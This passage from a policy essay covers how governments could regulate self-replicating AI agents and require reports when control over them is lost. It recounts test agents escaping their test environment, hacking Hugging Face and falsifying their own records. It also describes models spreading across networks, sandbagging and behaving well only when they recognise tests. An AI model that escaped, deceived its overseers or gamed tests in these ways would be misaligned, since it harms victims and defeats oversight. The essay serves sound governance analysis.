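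Both proposals would ban the ability to self-replicate, but it is too late for that because anyone can already download the Qwen models that replicated in Palisade's tests. Governments could still forbid people to let a system copy itself without approval. They would have to specify whose approval counts, because a criminal who launches a self-copying agent has also given it human approval.

Blycha and colleagues propose that every agent, including each copy, have its own entry in a public register before it can act. The entry would be tied to a legally responsible person or company. A written policy would state how many copies the agent may make, on which machines and for how long. Registered businesses and agencies would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Countries already require companies, cars and ships to register for similar reasons. A state that admitted only registered agents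 would have a form of consent, since it could set the terms on which foreign agents did business there.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in the proposal. Registration can't stop someone from running an open-weight model on hardware outside the system, and its benefits depend on what share of agents is registered. It also does little to prevent break-ins, because an agent can exploit a software flaw without presenting credentials. Registering all of OpenAI's July agents would not have made Hugging Face any safer. A register would be more useful against an agent that needs to rent servers or sell its work.

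The EU Code's more modest measure is a secure internal register of every device that stores an unreleased model's parameters. This wouldn't prevent an escape either, but it would help investigators identify legitimate copies.

### What the comparison with organisms assumes

The argument for treating autonomous AI like a modified organism has four premises:

- Tests before release show how the system will behave afterwards.
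- The rules apply before the system has a chance to escape.
- If an approval turns out to be a mistake, somebody can reverse it.
- Authorities can stop copies that get out.

Critics can dispute all of them, although AI probably does better than organisms on stopping copies.

### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI system may behave better because it is being tested, unlike a mosquito in a cage. The system may also deliberately do badly to hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The EU Code requires developers to minimise this kind of deception. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it can't make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. In February 2026 the company said it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more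 subjective judgement than it would like.

Tests provide less evidence about an agent that can tell when it is being tested. If a developer runs n tests and sees no break-out, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so after 30,000 clean tests the limit is one in 10,000. But if the agent recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only the other 3,000 provide information about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, and the limit rises to one in 1,000. A developer that launched 10,000 such agents could see ten break-outs. If the agent recognises every test, the tests provide no information about what it would do elsewhere.

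A model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic told Claude during some hacking tests that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environments connected, so the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

A regulator could respond by placing the burden of proof on the developer. Inconclusive tests would count against a release, and the developer would have to show that its safeguards would work even if the model misbehaved. This rule is stricter than the Protocol, under which assessors shouldn't treat a lack of knowledge as proof of either danger or safety. The rule could block many harmless systems, so it makes more sense for agents that tests have shown can replicate than for every chatbot.

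Assessors of AI also have some advantages. They can examine a model's internal activity and written reasoning, and train it to show its full abilities. They can run thousands of tests in a few days, while someone assessing a modified oak might wait decades for it to produce acorns. Tests are likely to be much better evidence of what an AI system can do than of what it will choose to do.

### An exemption for the laboratory

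The Protocol exempts organisms in contained use from its approval procedure. The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A rule like this could exempt internal tests like the one the July agents escaped from, as well as research models that the developer never sells.

Other rules partly fill the gap, though they all leave the assessment to the developer. Under the EU Code, developers run lighter tests during development and shouldn't continue with a model whose risks they find unacceptable, but a full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market. Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its risk reports would cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risks, including any that carry out large-scale research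 autonomously. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

European law on laboratories offers a better model than the Protocol. An EU directive divides work with genetically modified microbes into four classes of risk. For the two highest, a laboratory needs official consent before it starts. If the premises already have consent for such work, the authority has 45 days to decide. Otherwise it has 90. A regulator could similarly license the environments in which companies test hacking agents whose safeguards are switched off. Licensing the environment rather than each test would make sense, because a 45-day wait for every new model would delay safety research along with other work.

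After discovering that its models had reached real systems, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and examined 9.2 million of them more closely. It confirmed four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner (Anthropic). A basic inspection, such as trying to open a website from inside those test environments, might have found the problem in minutes.

The July case would have been harder to catch, because OpenAI's agents got out through a shared internal service, a route that a single inspection could easily have missed. But a licence could also require the company to stop testing as soon as it learns that agents have got out, and OpenAI knew that they had by the end of May.

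### Parameters that nobody can recall

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it after a bad decision. Once the developer has published the parameters, an order to withdraw them affects only the developer's own website, and other people's copies keep working. An open-weight release resembles the release of a self-sustaining gene drive in that even the smallest first step may be irreversible.

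Under the EU Code, a developer's duty to secure a model ends when it makes the parameters public. The duty also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This second exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one, but less sense for misalignment, because an escaped model could do harm because of its aims even if criminals have better models. Whenever somebody in any country publishes a more capable model, developers of weaker ones also lose a legal reason to guard them.

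An approval rule could treat publishing a model's parameters as a separate, irreversible decision. Assessors would assume that users will remove the safeguards, and would test the model without them. The developer could first offer access through its own servers and publish the parameters only after some experience. The Code lists this kind of staged release as a possible safety measure. Researchers have suggested a similar sequence for gene drives, starting with the release of a self-limiting mosquito.

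This would slow independent researchers and small companies that rely on open models. It would also work only if most countries with capable developers took part, because a model published in one country is available everywhere within hours. Otherwise, as with gene drives, the most optimistic government would in effect decide for all the others.

### Computers with an off switch

An AI system needs chips and electricity that somebody owns, whereas mosquitoes find their own food, which no government could cut off across a continent. Cloud companies already measure their customers' use for billing and can cut a customer off. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* notes that nearly all AI systems run in third-party data centres, where shutting them down is fairly simple, but that systems on local devices are harder to shut down. Limits on use and quick shutdowns would both lower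 R, the average number of new copies each copy produces.

This advantage may be shrinking. Blycha and colleagues describe an October 2026 study by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to every machine on an eight-machine network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the result is weak evidence about well-defended networks. But they expect models small enough to run on commercial internet-connected devices to reach this ability by the end of 2026. Some cars, drones and robots also have chips suitable for running such models.

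Each generation in the study left notes for the next. The rate at which copies got the model running on new hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% in later generations. If R were proportional to that rate, an initial R of 0.6 could rise to about 1.1, and a shrinking population would start to grow. An assessor who approved the system after testing only the first copy would have underestimated how capable later copies would become.

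Control over computers is still a good basis for regulating large models, which need expensive chips and are likely to remain the most capable, but it would do much less to regulate small ones. An official can shut down a data centre by sending an order to one company. A small model could be running on ten thousand infected cameras and cars, which may all have different owners, most of whom won't know that anything is wrong.

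## Could states be bound to report a loss of control over AI and help stop it?

States could probably be bound to do both, but no treaty does this yet. Current reporting duties apply only to companies, which report to regulators in California or Brussels, and California's duty did not cover the July 2026 intrusion. A treaty like the 1986 nuclear conventions could require governments to warn each other and organise help. But it would do little unless developers first had to tell their own governments about escapes that haven't yet hurt anyone.

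### What counts as an incident in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES):

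- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. The law defines such risks by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
- A loss of control causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

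The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to report, but only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of such models have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine if they fail to do so.

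At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The intrusion comes closer to fitting the law's deception category, because some agents had falsified their own records. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the intrusion.

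The argument would then depend on whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge that. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which also analyses SB 53, calls it doubtful that any developer can make this judgment with confidence. The nuclear and biosafety treaties have the same weakness, because the government with the most to lose decides whether an accident is significant.

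### Attempts to widen the law

The governor has since ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers events like July's. LawAI proposes requiring developers to report a list of observable events, including a model circumventing its developer's controls and an autonomous cyberattack, even if no harm followed. Developers would also have to report near misses and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid the duty by not looking. LawAI would apply these rules to all of these developers' general-purpose models, because it expects more efficient training to produce models that are more capable than today's best but fall below the 10²⁶ threshold. Public data don't show whether the internal model behind most of the July attack passed the threshold.

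On 21 August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen its law by making developers monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure 18 days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

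In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, says such rules could protect established companies from competitors that can't afford the staff and technology, though the rules might still be necessary. The objection has some force against compulsory monitoring, since OpenAI says its new safeguards have been costly and have delayed research, but much less against a duty to send a one-page report.

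### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026 to align with California's law, applies from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred (Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025)). The reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to make rules under the Act (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). But the Act's definition of an incident closely follows California's, so the shorter deadline would probably not have applied to the July intrusion either.

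Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, also effective from January. It adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An auditor might find an escape the developer missed, though possibly months later.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the incident-reporting rules of all three states with federal ones. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, warns that if a court struck down the new federal duties, the state laws could stay displaced, leaving neither in force. A single national rule would otherwise suit a treaty well, because foreign governments deal with the federal government rather than with state agencies such as Cal OES.

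In the EU, developers of the most capable models have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025. The AI Office got its enforcement powers a year later, about three weeks after the July attack. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI points out that lawmakers wrote this definition for finished AI systems before they added the rules on general-purpose models. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, in which case stolen passwords don't count.

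The European Commission has tried to fix this in guidelines that add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of reportable incidents, and the EU Code of Practice does the same. Under the Code, a developer has five days to report such a breach after learning that its model was involved, or two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Neither document is binding. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so developers have one less reason to stay silent.

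OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, but according to LawAI, it did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. When the rules are unclear, a developer can choose which incidents to report.

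China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published that September, warns that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. It recommends keeping humans able to intervene, but it is only guidance and doesn't oblige China to warn anyone abroad. Separate Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within an hour. Those rules apply whatever the cause, so an escaped agent could trigger them without anyone having to classify it.

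### The July intrusion against the deadlines

OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test on about 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access. The table assumes that each rule was in force and covered the event, and that its time limit started on the day OpenAI made the connection.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | OpenAI tells Cal OES | 4 August |
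| RAISE Act | OpenAI tells New York's Department of Financial Services | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice | OpenAI tells the AI Office | 25 July |
| A treaty like the nuclear notification convention | The US government tells states that may be affected, and an international body | As soon as it knows |

None of these reports would have helped Hugging Face, because the attack ended on 13 July. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, before any of the fixed deadlines.

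The treaty would also have depended on OpenAI telling the US government about the escape, because a government can't warn its neighbours about something it hasn't heard of. Under present law, OpenAI had no clear duty to do so. The Australian breach shows the problem better, because the victim was a foreign government. Even if the United States had been bound to warn Australia "forthwith", it could have complied with the treaty without warning Australia, because no American official knew about the breach.

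An earlier trigger would have made much more difference. Some agents had reached the internet by the end of May, and an internal team had noticed. If the escape itself had been reportable, even California's 15-day deadline would have fallen in mid-June, almost a month before the attack. If the deadline had instead run from 27 June, when staff traced suspicious activity to the test, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 30 June, eight days before OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. A 15-day rule would have required one by 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

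It's unclear what a regulator would have done with a report on 30 June. OpenAI's responders had decided that the test could continue, and an official with less information might have agreed. But an official with no stake in finishing the test might at least have asked how the agents were communicating.

Hugging Face detected the attack first but couldn't tell where it came from, as happened to Sweden with the fallout from Chernobyl. On 16 July it wrote that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario its industry had been forecasting, but it didn't know whose agents they were. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, but it only obliges Cal OES to review reports from developers and doesn't let the agency demand a follow-up.

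A better rule would let a victim send the attacker's traces to an authority, which would ask every large developer to search its records within a day. OpenAI might then have had its answer on 17 July, the day it wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer. This would work for agents that run on a developer's own computers, but not for a copied open-weight model, because no developer has records of what it does.

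### Proposals for inspection and review

The best-known proposal for an international body came from OpenAI, whose leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The new body would inspect systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how companies deploy them. This role resembles the IAEA's work against nuclear weapons more than its voluntary work on safety.

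In the same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed something closer to the nuclear safety reviews. Their international AI organisation would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether a government's rules for its developers meet a minimum standard. Members would refuse imports of products that use AI from uncertified countries. The import ban would give the reviewers a sanction that the nuclear reviews lack, but it would also give governments a reason to dispute the verdicts.

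Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten (2025) propose that a network of national AI safety institutes audit models above a threshold of computing power, with authority to pause their development. The audits would also cover information security and company governance. A threshold based on computing power would miss small models, which can already replicate.

States would agree more easily to a peer review without certificates or pauses. Each government would report on how it supervises its AI developers and answer written questions from the others. Few countries have leading developers, so the reviewers could cover them all. Their judgments would have a weaker basis than those of nuclear regulators, who agree fairly well on what makes a reactor safe.

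According to Mission Local, OpenAI's outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A foreign government would most want answers to those questions, so the country or company under such a review shouldn't be able to exclude them.

### Hotlines and emergency plans

In September 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for agreements on emergency preparedness. Each state would have a national authority that detects and responds to AI incidents, and these authorities would draw up a global contingency plan together. In August 2025 Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, suggested a hotline between senior Chinese and American AI officials for real-time alerts when a model crosses a safety threshold or behaves unexpectedly.

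A hotline would be cheap, and states could build on existing contact points. In 2024 the United Nations opened a directory of government contact points for serious computer incidents. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime also requires its parties to staff a contact point around the clock. But that network is for investigating criminal offences, and a break-in by an AI agent may not be an offence if nobody intended it. Governments could solve this with a short agreement to use the same contact points for AI incidents, whatever the cause.

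RAND Europe's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) argues that governments and developers lack a shared definition of loss of control and an agreed process for escalating a warning, and that they should settle both in advance. Otherwise officials could spend the first day of an emergency debating whether a loss of control had occurred.

A state trying to stop an escaped agent would mostly need ordinary help from other states, such as getting a cloud company to shut down a machine, cancelling stolen passwords, or copying logs before anyone deletes them. An assistance treaty could set out who pays and protect foreign technicians from lawsuits, as the nuclear assistance treaty does. It would also need to let governments help remotely and at any hour, because a team sent by plane would arrive far too late.

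If such measures failed, the remaining options would be drastic. Michael Vermeer examined three of them for RAND in 2025: detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude to disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. He found serious drawbacks in all three. The first two would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect, and the third would mean releasing another self-spreading program. These drawbacks are a strong reason for states to warn each other early.

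### Can warnings work without a radiation monitor?

Foreign governments can't detect an escaped AI agent the way they detected Chernobyl's fallout. The nearest equivalents to radiation monitors are the logs of companies under attack, unexplained bills for computing power, and decoy servers that defenders set up to attract intruders. These worked reasonably well in July. But an agent that quietly rents a server and attacks nobody might not show up in any of them, so an AI treaty would depend more on developers' honesty than the nuclear treaty does. Requiring cloud companies to report too could reduce that dependence.

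Secrecy is a harder problem, because developers won't want rivals to learn how a model works and governments won't want to describe military systems. Commercial secrets can be protected fairly well, since a useful warning gives the time, the suspected targets and the traces to look for, without any model parameters. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes giving safety-critical information to governments and other developers, and key information to independent experts as well. California is more restrictive. According to LawAI, Cal OES can pass reports to the federal government but not to other developers. Those developers may be exposed to the same failure.

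This problem is harder to solve for military systems. The nuclear notification convention doesn't require states to report weapons accidents, which are covered only by a voluntary promise, and governments would probably insist on the same exception for military AI. That exception could cover agents built to break into foreign networks, which would be among the most dangerous systems to lose control of.

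A program can also spread much faster than a cloud of dust. The Palisade copies reached a third country in under three hours. If an escaped population doubled every 12 hours, it would be 4 times as large after one day, 64 times after three days and about 1,000 times after five. At that rate it would be about a billion times as large after 15 days, when California's report would be due, but the agents would run out of suitable machines long before then.

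The usual answer is to separate the alarm from the full report, as the nuclear convention does by requiring a state to send what it knows at once and the details later. For AI, the alarm should probably come within an hour or two of discovery, and cloud companies would need instructions prepared in advance. Even a late warning has some value, because it could stop later agents from using passwords and notes that earlier ones left behind.

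When a state detects an attack, it may be unclear for days whose AI agent is responsible, or whether an AI agent is involved at all. A government might also stay silent because a warning could look like an admission of wrongdoing. The treaty could therefore borrow the EU's rule that a report is not such an admission, and let states send warnings marked "source unknown". It could also let a state that detects an attack ask the others whether any of their developers has lost control of an agent.

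A government caught spying could abuse this by falsely blaming a runaway AI, and the claim would be hard to disprove. But it can already make that excuse without a treaty. If it had promised to warn others of real escapes, its failure to send a warning would count against it.

### Agreement with and without a disaster

Governments adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after Chernobyl. The disaster pushed them to act, but they moved so fast partly because experts had already written voluntary guidelines, which the negotiators could turn into duties. After an AI disaster, governments might face similar pressure but have no text ready, or there might be no functioning governments to negotiate one.

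No disaster like Chernobyl prompted the Cartagena Protocol. The Convention on Biological Diversity had required its members in 1992 to consider such a treaty, before farmers grew modified crops on a large scale. Many developing countries wanted the right to know what they were importing and to refuse it, and they had some leverage because exporters wanted access to their markets. The main exporting countries resisted, and talks in Cartagena collapsed in 1999, but governments adopted the protocol in Montreal the next year.

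| | Nuclear notification | Cartagena Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Main pressure for a treaty | A disaster | Importing countries' concerns |
| Time to agree | Five months | Almost eight years from the 1992 mandate |
| Main gap in membership or scope | Weapons | The United States and other large growers |
| Main gap in enforcement | The accident state judges whether to warn | Parties seldom publish escapes |

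Two treaties are too few to show what causes states to agree, but they do show that agreement doesn't require a disaster. They also suggest that each route has drawbacks. The biosafety negotiations took a long time, and several of the countries that mattered most didn't join. The nuclear negotiators got those countries to join by accepting vague terms, and the 2017 ruthenium release went unreported.

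AI is currently more like the biosafety case. Most countries use models built elsewhere, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Governments with large markets could make such reports a condition of selling there. The EU is the obvious place to start. LawAI notes that the AI Act already allows European regulators to share some of what they learn with American ones, and OpenAI has called for common global standards on incident reporting.

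The obstacle is political. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a US government that has actively opposed state regulation of leading models, and international meetings that have turned from safety towards investment and sovereignty. It also describes signs of consensus on safety frameworks among American states and foreign governments. A full inspection agency looks out of reach in these conditions. An agreement to share contact points and warn one another when an agent escapes would require much less. Governments that weren't ready to sign could still negotiate the text and practise using it, so that they would have something to adopt after a later scare, even a fairly small one.
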